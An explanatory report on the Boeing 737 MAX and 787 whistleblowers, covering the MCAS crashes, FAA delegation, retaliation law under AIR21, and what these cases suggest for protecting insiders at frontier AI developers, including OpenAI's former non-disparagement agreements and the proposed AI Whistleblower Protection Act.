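# The Boeing 737 MAX and 787 whistleblowers as a precedent for insiders at AI developers

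## The aircraft, the accidents and the three insiders

Ed Pierson, John Barnett and Sam Salehpour all worked for Boeing, and each warned that the company was putting production speed ahead of quality. Each said that Boeing ignored his warning or punished him for it. All three are whistleblowers, meaning current or former employees who report danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. Their cases now come up in debates about how to protect employees who see danger at frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) and how competition affects safety.

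Of the three whistleblowers, only Pierson raised concerns about the 737 MAX. Barnett's case concerns the 787, a larger long-haul jet, and Salehpour's concerns the 787 and the 777. The 737 MAX accidents are still the background to all three cases, because they led Congress to examine Boeing's conduct.

### The two crashes and MCAS

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a jet that was first certified in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft and oversees their manufacture, approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017, and it began carrying passengers that May. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The fullest public account of how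 MCAS was developed and how it failed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote after an 18-month investigation.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. When that sensor registered too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. A falsely high reading had the same effect on an aircraft flying normally. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but the sensor still gave a false reading, so MCAS activated again.

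Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches in the flight deck that removed electrical power from the stabilizer control. But they first had to recognise the fault, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, Boeing kept that result from the FAA and its customers, though no rule required the company to share it.

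On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, false readings set off MCAS. A third pilot, riding in the jump seat, worked out the problem and talked the other two through using the cutout switches. They landed safely, but the captain logged the warnings and not the use of the switches. On 29 October a new crew, who did not know the switches had been used, took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as they tried to raise it. Thirteen minutes after takeoff the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

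Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with no known technical trouble. Soon after takeoff its left sensor began sending false readings, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The MAX was still out of service when the House committee reported 18 months later.

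Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. According to Africanews (2022), Ethiopia's transport minister said that in the second crash the sensor failed, the bad data triggered MCAS, and the pilots lost control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, agreed that MCAS played a role but wanted the crew's handling of trim and thrust added as a cause, according to AIN (2022). The NTSB also concluded that a bird had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane, and noted that Boeing had by then sent information on MCAS to every MAX operator. Pierson suspects that factory conditions contributed to both crashes, a link that Boeing called "completely unfounded" in a statement reported in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*.

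Each software change that Boeing announced after the crashes addresses a part of the failure. MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column.

### How Boeing's own staff check for the FAA

The FAA must certify a new airliner before a US manufacturer can sell it. The agency lacks the staff to examine every system itself, and the law allows it to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer. Under the present scheme, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees, who were called authorized representatives during the MAX's certification. They remain employed by the company while they test and inspect the design against FAA rules and sign on the agency's behalf. The FAA is supposed to review their work before it issues the certificate,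 with more scrutiny where the risk is higher.

Delegating certification work to manufacturers is defensible. Their engineers know the product better than any outsider, regulators in other countries also delegate, and the FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years. The agency planned to delegate the well-understood, low-risk items and keep the safety-critical and novel ones. On the MAX, it delegated more as the work went on, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval. Boeing had also not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn closer FAA attention to it.

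The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that this arrangement put the representatives in a conflict of interest. In an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, 39 percent of them reported "undue pressure". That same year, two years before the first crash, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty angle-of-attack data, the combination that later brought down both aircraft. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA, because nothing required it.

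One party's staff wrote the committee's report, and both Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee did not really dispute this, but argued that something is wrong with the rules if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months.

### The door plug

A manufacturing error caused the third accident, which did not involve MCAS. On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, flew off at 14,830 feet. The cabin lost pressure at once. Of the 177 people on board, seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

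The NTSB traced the cause in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). On 18 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug to repair rivets without filing the required paperwork. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the specialists Boeing assigned to that job were working. Because there was no record that the plug had been opened, no inspector checked that it had been closed properly. Four bolts that should have held it in place were missing, and it moved upward over successive flights until it came off, three months after Boeing delivered the aircraft. Investigators told the board that any one of the bolts would have prevented the accident (Michigan Public, 2025), and they still do not know who closed the plug.

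In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB looked beyond that unknown worker and blamed Boeing for failing to give staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the company's parts removal process "consistently and correctly", as quoted by CBS News. It also faulted the FAA for not making sure that Boeing fixed "repetitive and systemic" lapses in that process.

### Three men, three routes

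Ed Pierson joined Boeing in 2008 and finished there as a senior manager at Renton, where he oversaw production support for 737 final assembly. He also served 30 years in the US Navy, on active duty and in the reserves, and commanded an aviation squadron. *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019) dates each step of his warning and attaches the letters. On 9 June 2018 he bypassed several superiors and emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, to recommend stopping the production line. He repeated the advice in person on 18 July and retired, by his own account voluntarily, on 1 August.

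From then on he acted as a former employee. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, spoke three times with its general counsel in January 2019, and wrote to the board of directors on 19 February. Nineteen days later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and Pierson turned to the government. An NTSB investigator interviewed him in June 2019, but in August the agency told him that his concerns fell outside its role in the two investigations. He testified to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee on 11 December 2019 and to the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on 17 April 2024. He told the senators that he was by then running a campaign group, the Foundation for Aviation Safety (Pierson, 2024, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*).

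John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in Charleston, South Carolina, until 2017. He raised concerns with managers and then with federal agencies, including that the plant was losing track of defective parts. In his legal case against Boeing for retaliation, he gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken outside a courtroom. He died in March 2024 while the case was still open. He never testified to Congress, but a Senate subcommittee later published the transcript of his deposition.

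Sam Salehpour is a quality engineer who worked on the 787 and then the 777. His main concern was how Boeing joined the sections of the 787's fuselage. He complained inside the company, took the matter to the FAA, and testified at the same Senate hearing as Pierson on 17 April 2024. Unlike Pierson, he still worked for Boeing when he testified.

### AIR21, the law on retaliation

Retaliation means punishing an employee for making a report, for example by dismissal, transfer, exclusion or threats. In US aviation, the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), passed in 2000, prohibits it. Complaints go first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Department of Labor, which investigates how the employer treated the employee. The FAA receives a copy of each complaint and handles the safety problem itself.

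AIR21, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2001), bound only air carriers and their contractors and subcontractors, and it defined a contractor as a company doing safety-sensitive work by contract for an air carrier. An employee of a manufacturer therefore had to show that the manufacturer counted as a contractor to the airlines. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act* (2026) describes a parts maker that met the definition, partly because the FAA regulated it so closely. Barnett filed his complaint under these older terms. After the MAX crashes, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* (2020), which extended the term "contractor" to firms that do safety-sensitive design or production work for a manufacturer. AIR21 now also directly covers holders of aircraft design and production certificates, such as Boeing.

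A protected report, meaning one for which the law forbids retaliation, must concern a violation or alleged violation of an FAA rule or another federal law on aviation safety. The employee may make it to the employer, including their own manager, or to the federal government, but the law does not list the press. The employee must believe that a violation has occurred or is likely, and a reasonable person with the same training must be able to believe it too, but the employee need not be right or able to cite the regulation. AIR21 also protects people who refuse work that they reasonably believe would break a safety rule. Someone who warns of a danger that no rule forbids has a weaker claim to protection. If Boeing's and the FAA's account of the MAX's certification is right, MCAS was a danger of that kind.

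The employee has 90 days from the retaliation to complain to OSHA. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* lists a broad range of acts that can count as retaliation, from dismissal to isolating or mocking someone. The complaint must set out a protected report, the employer's knowledge or suspicion of it, an adverse action, and circumstances that suggest the report and the action are connected. If it does, OSHA asks the employer for its side and investigates.

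The burden of proof favours the employee, who has to show only that the report was a contributing factor. OSHA defines this as a factor that affected the outcome in any way, alone or with other factors. The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. That is a much higher standard than the ordinary civil test of "more likely than not".

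If OSHA upholds the complaint, it can order the employer to reinstate the employee with back pay, and to pay compensation and legal costs. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before a Department of Labor administrative law judge. The judge considers the case afresh, and each side can demand documents from the other. An objection suspends every part of OSHA's order except reinstatement. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the department's Administrative Review Board, and then to a federal court of appeals.

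The statute, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, allows 60 days for the investigation and 120 days after a hearing for the final order. If a case overruns, the employee cannot move it to a federal trial court, because AIR21 has no "kick-out" clause allowing this. Barnett complained in 2017, and the Department of Labor had still not decided his case when he died seven years later.

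## What the insiders reported and how much was confirmed

There is good evidence that much of what Pierson, Barnett and Salehpour described was real. The evidence that it was dangerous is thinner and more disputed, and the case that factory faults caused the two MAX crashes is weak. These questions are separate because a factory in disarray can still produce sound aircraft, and a dangerous defect can go for years without hurting anyone.

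### Pierson and the Renton factory

In early 2018, late parts held up work on the 737 at Renton, and the delays spread. According to Pierson, more than ten times as many jobs as normal were behind schedule, and the share of aircraft rolling out on time routinely fell below 10 percent. Planned overtime more than doubled. Mechanics did work out of sequence, at a different place or time than planned. Recorded quality defects rose by more than 30 percent, many of them in wiring, including chafed, cut and pinched wires.

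Pierson argued that tired people doing jobs out of sequence and under pressure miss inspections, leave paperwork incomplete and make mistakes. He did not claim to have found a defect that would bring down an aircraft. In his email of 9 June 2018, he told Scott Campbell he feared "inadvertently imbedding safety hazard(s) into our airplanes". He wanted Boeing to stop the production line so workers could regroup and finish the aircraft safely. Campbell replied that safety and quality came before schedule, but did not take up the proposal.

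They met on 18 July. Pierson said he had seen the military halt operations over lesser problems, and, by his account, Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson also asked for an engineering and quality analysis of whether Boeing needed to alert its customers. Campbell promised one, but, as far as Pierson knows, Boeing never acted on his recommendations.

Boeing's lawyers gave Pierson a fuller answer after the Lion Air crash. In January 2019 the general counsel, Michael Luttig, told him that all the 737s in service had passed thorough inspections after manufacture and that Boeing had seen no issues in the rest of the fleet. Pierson asked for an independent team to study the production data and interview workers. On 14 February Luttig's colleague Padraic Fennelly wrote that Boeing had considered his information and that nothing in its data suggested "embedded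 quality or safety issues".

Boeing's own statements largely support Pierson's account of conditions in the factory, a separate question from the danger the lawyers addressed. *Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed* (Pierson, 2021) quotes press reports from 2018 that Boeing ran out of room for unfinished aircraft, parked them in staff car parks and asked the city of Renton for space, citing an "emergency production challenge". By September, 53 undelivered jets stood outside the plant, and executives told analysts they were adding about 600 workers to deal with the backlog. An inspector told the Seattle Times that workers were taking apart finished electronics racks to replace faulty wire bundles.

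Pierson tried to show that the aircraft were dangerous by counting safety incidents other than the two crashes. He found 13 on MAX aircraft built in late 2017 or 2018, and in seven of them the pilots diverted or turned back. Together, the crashes and incidents involved 15 of the 371 MAX aircraft then in service, or 4 percent. Pierson told the House committee that he could not compare this figure statistically with other aircraft. New aircraft types often have early faults, so without that comparison the figure does not establish that Renton's jets were worse than other new ones.

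Later events offer stronger support for Pierson's claims. He told the Senate in April 2024 that the FAA had just linked uncommanded rolls on the MAX to chafed wiring, one of the faults he had seen in 2018. The month before, Fortune (2024) reported that a six-week FAA audit of MAX production had found that Boeing broke rules on process control and parts handling and storage. The missing paperwork behind the door plug accident was also the kind of lapse he had predicted. However, the audit and the accident concern later production, so they are weak evidence about the aircraft built in 2018.

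### Barnett and the missing parts

Barnett's complaint about the 787 plant in Charleston concerned nonconforming parts, which do not meet their approved design and which the factory must track, repair or scrap. Boeing kept them in a secure store so nobody could fit them by mistake. Barnett said that parts went missing from the store and that scrap parts turned up on the production line. He also alleged that rushed workers had fitted substandard parts to aircraft, according to Popular Science's *Dish soap, hotel key cards, and confusion*.

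The FAA confirmed Barnett's claim about the tracking of parts. Its 2017 review found that Boeing had lost track of 53 nonconforming parts, and Boeing later said it had resolved the findings and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. The review did not establish where the parts had gone, and without records nobody can tell whether a missing part was scrapped or installed on an aircraft. Barnett's more alarming claim, that aircraft were flying with bad parts, rests mainly on his own account. When he died in March 2024, the 787 had never had a fatal crash.

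Three months later, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a similar complaint about a different aircraft, the 737. In *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), another insider alleged that Boeing had lost some nonconforming parts and hidden others. This is also an allegation, but it makes Barnett's complaint harder to treat as a dispute between one man and one plant.

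### Salehpour and the fuselage joins

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage from large composite barrels. Small gaps remain where the sections meet, and workers fill them with thin pieces called shims. *Boeing defends 787, 777 against whistleblower charges* (Hamilton, 2024) explains that this is ordinary practice among aircraft manufacturers. Boeing's specification requires a shim for any gap over 0.005 inches, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of paper.

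Before measuring the gap between two parts, workers press them together with a force called fit-up force. *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (Salehpour, 2024) gives the specified force as 10 pounds per foot of join. If workers press much harder, the parts bend and the gap closes, so it may measure too small to need a shim. The fasteners then hold the bent parts together, which puts lasting stress on the join. Salehpour fears that the join will eventually crack from fatigue (weakening from repeated loads), and that a visual inspection would generally not reveal the damage beforehand.

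He says that in late 2020 he saw Boeing using far more than the recommended force to speed up production, but he gives inconsistent figures. In one passage he says the force was about 165 times the recommended level, which would be 1,650 pounds per foot. In another he says Boeing was using 100 pounds, without giving a length. If he meant 100 pounds per foot, that would be ten times the recommended level.

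Salehpour's evidence on the gaps is firmer, because it comes from Boeing's own documents. Inspections found 2,546 fasteners at gaps over the 0.005-inch limit, and the largest gap was 0.035 inches, seven times the limit. In data on 28 aircraft, up to 98.7 percent of the gaps over the limit in certain sections had no shim. In autumn 2021 a Boeing researcher estimated that excessive force and improper shimming could cut an aircraft's life from 53,400 flights to 11,800. Salehpour believes the problem affects more than 1,000 aircraft in service, a large extrapolation from data on 28.

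Boeing replied at a media briefing on 15 April 2024, two days before Salehpour testified. According to Michigan Public, its engineers said the 787's composite skin is nearly immune to the fatigue that weakens aluminium, and that 99 percent of the time the force applied in assembly leaves a gap of no more than 0.005 inches. Boeing also said it had found no fatigue in the composite structure of a test airframe after 165,000 simulated flights, compared with a design life of 44,000. Salehpour rejected Boeing's account in sworn testimony and gave the Senate subcommittee a large set of internal documents, according to The Chronicle.

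Boeing's 99 percent and Salehpour's 98.7 percent can both be correct because they measure different things. Boeing's figure is the share of all gaps that fall within the limit, while Salehpour's is the share of oversized gaps that had no shim. If 1,000 out of 100,000 gaps were too large and 987 of those had no shim, both figures would hold. The remaining dispute is over whether the oversized gaps matter and whether pressing harder hides others.

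Boeing's best answer is the fatigue test, but it settles the matter only if the test airframe had joins like those Salehpour describes, and he says nobody at Boeing could point him to a test using the higher force. His figure of 11,800 flights is also a projection and isn't based on an observed crack. The absence of such an accident so far doesn't settle the question, because a 787 built in 2021 and making two flights a day would not reach 11,800 flights until about 2037. The 787's first fatal crash, of Air India flight 171 in June 2025, doesn't bear on his claim because India's preliminary report describes both engines losing their fuel supply just after takeoff.

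Other evidence shows that work on the 787 did not always match the specification or the records. Boeing acknowledged two production defects that led it to ground some of the aircraft, and the FAA reviewed the plant's quality control (Fox Business, *FAA reviews Boeing quality control lapses at 787 Dreamliner plant*). In 2024 an employee reported that workers in South Carolina had recorded tests of the join between wing and body without doing them. Boeing told the FAA, which opened an investigation (FLYING, *FAA Launches Investigation Into Boeing 787 Production Line*). Neither case concerned fit-up force. The FAA also looked into Salehpour's own claims in 2024, but it does not appear to have published a finding that settles them. In September 2024, Senate staff still called the shortcuts "allegations" (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures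 and Pressure to Prioritize Profits*).

Salehpour's complaint about the 777 depends more on what he saw himself. He says that Boeing changed how it assembled the fuselage without redesigning the parts to suit, and that he saw workers force misaligned parts together with cranes and, in one case, by jumping on them. Boeing defended both the 777 and the 787.

### Did factory faults contribute to the crashes?

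False sensor readings set off MCAS in both crashes. Pierson asks why sensors failed on two aircraft that were only a few months old. The question is fair, and changing the software does not resolve it. He suspects that conditions at Renton led to defects in the sensors or wiring, and that these defects set off both accidents.

The NTSB turned down his request to examine the manufacturing history of both aircraft and, as he told the Senate in 2024, did not investigate the factory after the crashes. The FAA handled his later letter as a report to its safety hotline. His theory was therefore never tested directly, but most of the evidence investigators examined about the sensors counts against it.

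The Lion Air aircraft began to show faults on 9 October 2018, 55 days after delivery. Later tests found a broken wire in the original left sensor, which the mechanic in Denpasar replaced on 28 October. Epoxy had trapped a loop of the wire between two materials that expand at different rates, and repeated temperature changes had strained the wire until it broke. This looks like a manufacturing defect, and it could explain many of the early faults. But the defect was in a part made by a supplier, Collins Aerospace, and that sensor was no longer on the aircraft when it crashed.

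The replacement sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. Indonesian investigators, whose report Pierson quotes at length, concluded that someone had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair at Xtra Aerospace, a Florida firm. Nobody saw the mistake happen, but investigators produced a similar error by leaving a switch on the calibration tool in the wrong position. The Lion Air mechanic who fitted the sensor could not prove that he had tested it properly afterward, and the photographs he offered showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked Xtra's repair certificate, citing poor records among other failings, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

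Pierson objects that the investigators turned a possibility into a firm conclusion, and that a sensor fitted on 28 October cannot explain faults from earlier in the month. He is right about the earlier faults, but the flight recorder shows the 21-degree error on both flights after the replacement and on none before it. For a wiring fault from Renton to have caused the error, it would have to have begun, by coincidence, just as the mechanic changed the sensor.

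The Ethiopian crash is harder to settle. Seconds after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stayed near 15. In the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the first stall warning sounds at 05:38:43 and the first officer calls out an anti-ice caution six seconds later. That caution comes on three to five seconds after the heater in the sensor's vane loses current. The heater and the angle reading therefore failed at almost the same moment.

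The Ethiopian bureau concluded that unexplained electrical and electronic faults had disabled the heater and corrupted the reading. It thought production defects were the likely source. The aircraft had given erratic altitude readings in December 2018 and had faults in its auxiliary power unit days before the crash, which fits this view. The NTSB complained that it had given the bureau evidence for a bird strike, which the final report left out.

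A bird strike is the better explanation because one blow could account for both failures. An electrical fault in the heater explains them less easily. Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* points out that there was no risk of icing that day, so the loss of heating alone should not have made the sensor misread. Collins also found no electrical fault that matched the circumstances. Both sides had interests to protect, since Collins made the sensor, the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft, and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. But France's accident investigators, whose stake was less obvious, also rejected the theory of production defects, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

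According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, even the Ethiopian bureau gave the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. That flaw was in the design of every MAX, so stopping the production line in June 2018, as Pierson urged, would not have removed it.

### Who doubted MCAS before the crashes

Internal emails reviewed by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee show that a few Boeing employees had asked about the flaw years earlier. On 17 December 2015, an engineer who was also an FAA authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS misfire. The following March, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, allowing it to act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of the original 0.6.

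In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against him as he tried to trim the aircraft. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor recommended entering the problem in Boeing's fault-tracking process. Another employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down on either of the flights that crashed. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which happened in both accidents. On 22 June participants in a review meeting decided that possible false sensor data did not require a redesign, and that the changes they had agreed on needed no more flight tests.

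Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered the problem and judged that crews could handle it with familiar techniques. But Boeing already had contrary evidence from the simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Staff updated the internal document that recorded this test six times between 2015 and 2018.

Senior managers had also worried about MCAS, but as a threat to Boeing's plan to keep pilot training short. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, listed it among the risks to that plan in May 2013. Weeks later, employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might require more certification work and training. An authorized representative approved the idea.

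There is no record of anyone taking the safety doubts outside Boeing before the Lion Air crash, which limits what we can learn about whistleblowers from the MAX. The engineers asked good questions, received wrong or complacent answers and apparently did not pursue the matter. Protection from retaliation helps people who are convinced of a danger and afraid to report it, and nothing in the emails suggests that these engineers saw themselves in that position. Pierson was convinced and did speak up, but his knowledge was of the factory. Other insiders contacted the FAA only after the second crash. Its hotline received four reports on 5 April 2019, including one about damage to the wiring of an angle-of-attack sensor.

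## Retaliation and legal protection, at Boeing and at AI developers

Barnett and Salehpour both said Boeing punished them for speaking up. Pierson retired voluntarily and complained instead that nobody acted on his warnings. Barnett's case shows the most about how AIR21 works in practice, because he pursued it for seven years.

### What happened to Barnett and Salehpour

Barnett said in his deposition that superiors in Charleston told him to falsify records so that the plant could close its files on lost parts. He insisted that staff find the parts or report them missing to the FAA, and he said the answer was, "We are not reporting anything to the FAA." He also said that when he insisted on quality inspections, a manager berated him for stopping production, and about five people stood over him with their arms crossed, asking which rule barred them from going ahead.

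On 19 January 2017 he complained to the FAA about the parts, and that year he also complained to OSHA about retaliation. The FAA set out its findings two months later, on 21 March, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. OSHA, which has 60 days for an investigation, took about four years and then found for Boeing. This was partly because the FAA could interview staff and compare records with parts, while OSHA had to decide why managers had treated one employee as they did.

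Barnett objected to OSHA's finding, which sent the case to a Department of Labor judge. He gave evidence on 7 and 8 March 2024 and was due to continue on 9 March. He died that morning, and the coroner ruled his death a suicide.

Barnett's family sued Boeing a year later. According to Tully's *Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's tragic suicide note* (2025), they argued that the company's treatment of him had caused the depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress that led to his death. Boeing said it was saddened and offered its condolences. In September 2025 it agreed to pay at least $50,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). Because the case was settled, no trial decided whether Boeing had retaliated. Only OSHA officially ruled on that question in Barnett's lifetime, and it ruled against him.

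Salehpour described a series of milder steps. In April and May 2021 he presented his concerns about the 787 joins to managers. Some colleagues agreed that the matter should go higher but, he says, feared retaliation if they took it there. In June he invited about 30 people to a meeting, and his manager made him shorten it and drop most of the guests. The manager later cancelled another meeting, and in 2022 Boeing moved Salehpour to the 777 against his will. After he raised problems there in April 2023, he says, his supervisor told him, "I would have killed anyone who said what you said" if they had come from another group. He filed an ethics complaint with evidence of the threat, but a year later he still reported to the same supervisor.

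Retaliation through transfers or exclusion from meetings is hard to prove, because managers also do these things for ordinary reasons. Even an employee who wins may not get the job back quickly. Whistleblowers Blog's *Boeing CEO Questioned on Whistleblower Retaliation at Senate Hearing* quotes the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which blames OSHA's delays on a staff shortage. The firm also says that for decades a loophole has let aviation companies ignore OSHA's reinstatement orders while a case continues.

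### Boeing's answers and its internal channel

Boeing contested Barnett's case. When Salehpour went public, the company said it encourages employees to speak up (Fortune, 2024). Boeing's policy forbids retaliation. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told senators in April 2025 that the company had thoroughly investigated all past claims and corrected any retaliation it found.

His predecessor, Dave Calhoun, was less precise when Richard Blumenthal asked him at a Senate hearing in June 2024 how many employees Boeing had fired for retaliating against whistleblowers. Calhoun said he did not have the number, "but I know it happens." In context, "it" meant the firings, though his answer still implies that some retaliation occurs. He gave no examples, and he admitted that he had not spoken directly to any of the whistleblowers, according to Rose in *Boeing hearing is a moment of vindication for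 whistleblowers*.

Boeing can cite a case in which speaking up worked. After the employee in South Carolina reported that colleagues had recorded tests they had not done, the head of the 787 programme praised the employee in a memo to staff. Rogelberg (2024) reported that Boeing meant to "celebrate" the employee.

In June 2024, Senate staff published allegations about lost and hidden 737 parts from Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton. He says that at a meeting in August 2023 a senior manager ordered staff to cancel and delete the records that marked parts as nonconforming. Mohawk reported this through Speak Up, Boeing's internal system for safety concerns. Months passed without visible action, and then, he alleges, Boeing sent his report to the same group of managers he had accused. According to Quartz, he complained to OSHA on 11 June 2024 and says he has suffered retaliation for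 using Speak Up.

Mohawk's claims are still allegations, but a company could easily make the mistake he describes. It may routinely send a technical complaint to the managers who run the operation, because they are often the people best able to assess it. If the complaint is about their own orders, they then judge themselves and may learn who accused them. The South Carolina report avoided this problem because the accused were fellow workers, and management had no obvious reason to suppress it.

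Stories about retaliation also affect people who have never made a report. OPB's *Another Boeing whistleblower says he faced retaliation for reporting ‘shortcuts’* (2024) reports that Davin Fischer, a former 737 mechanic, says Boeing demoted him and then fired him in 2019 after he objected to the pace of work. It also describes employees who hesitate to speak up because a friend who did was moved or written up for minor things.

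### Dangers that no law forbids

Barnett could cite FAA rules on tracking parts. Aviation has so many safety rules that a dangerous practice will often break one of them, so AIR21's focus on violations limits whistleblowers less than it might seem to. An employee of an AI developer has far fewer rules to cite.

Two former OpenAI insiders testified about whistleblower protection before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Helen Toner, a former board member, said that many worrying practices in the industry are legal, so nobody can be sure that existing whistleblower laws apply. An employee would have to guess, for instance, whether a safety problem was enough of a financial matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned that February, asked for protection that covers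 suspected dangers to society as well as suspected crimes. He also wanted a clear point of contact in government, staffed by people who understand the subject and can act.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose safety test shows that its new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee then tells a government agency in confidence. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find that the company had committed a crime, but beforehand it is unclear whether its conduct is illegal. If the company fired the employee, the law might offer no remedy.

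Contracts made speaking out even riskier at OpenAI. Until 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, left in April 2024 and refused to sign, putting at risk equity worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth.

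After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released most former staff from the clause. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders, adds that Anthropic also dropped such clauses from its standard agreements.

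On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism and not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring.

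OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and recognises an employee's right to report to government. AIWI criticises the policy because its protections may be voluntary and because it does not clearly separate the people who investigate a report from the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives. Without that separation, the reporting channel could fail in the way Mohawk describes.

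### The federal bill and its debt to AIR21

The main proposal in Congress is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June Grassley and Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which gives the protections their best chance of a vote.

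The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security weakness that could let someone steal a model
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

Insiders at AI developers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. A reasonable belief would be enough, and no contract could waive the right.

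According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the bill would have the Secretary of Labor handle complaints under AIR21, the aviation statute, including its rules on the burden of proof. Unlike AIR21, the bill would let employees take their case to a federal court and a jury if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Under that rule, Barnett could have gone to court after six months. The bill might also inherit the reinstatement loophole unless Congress closes it.

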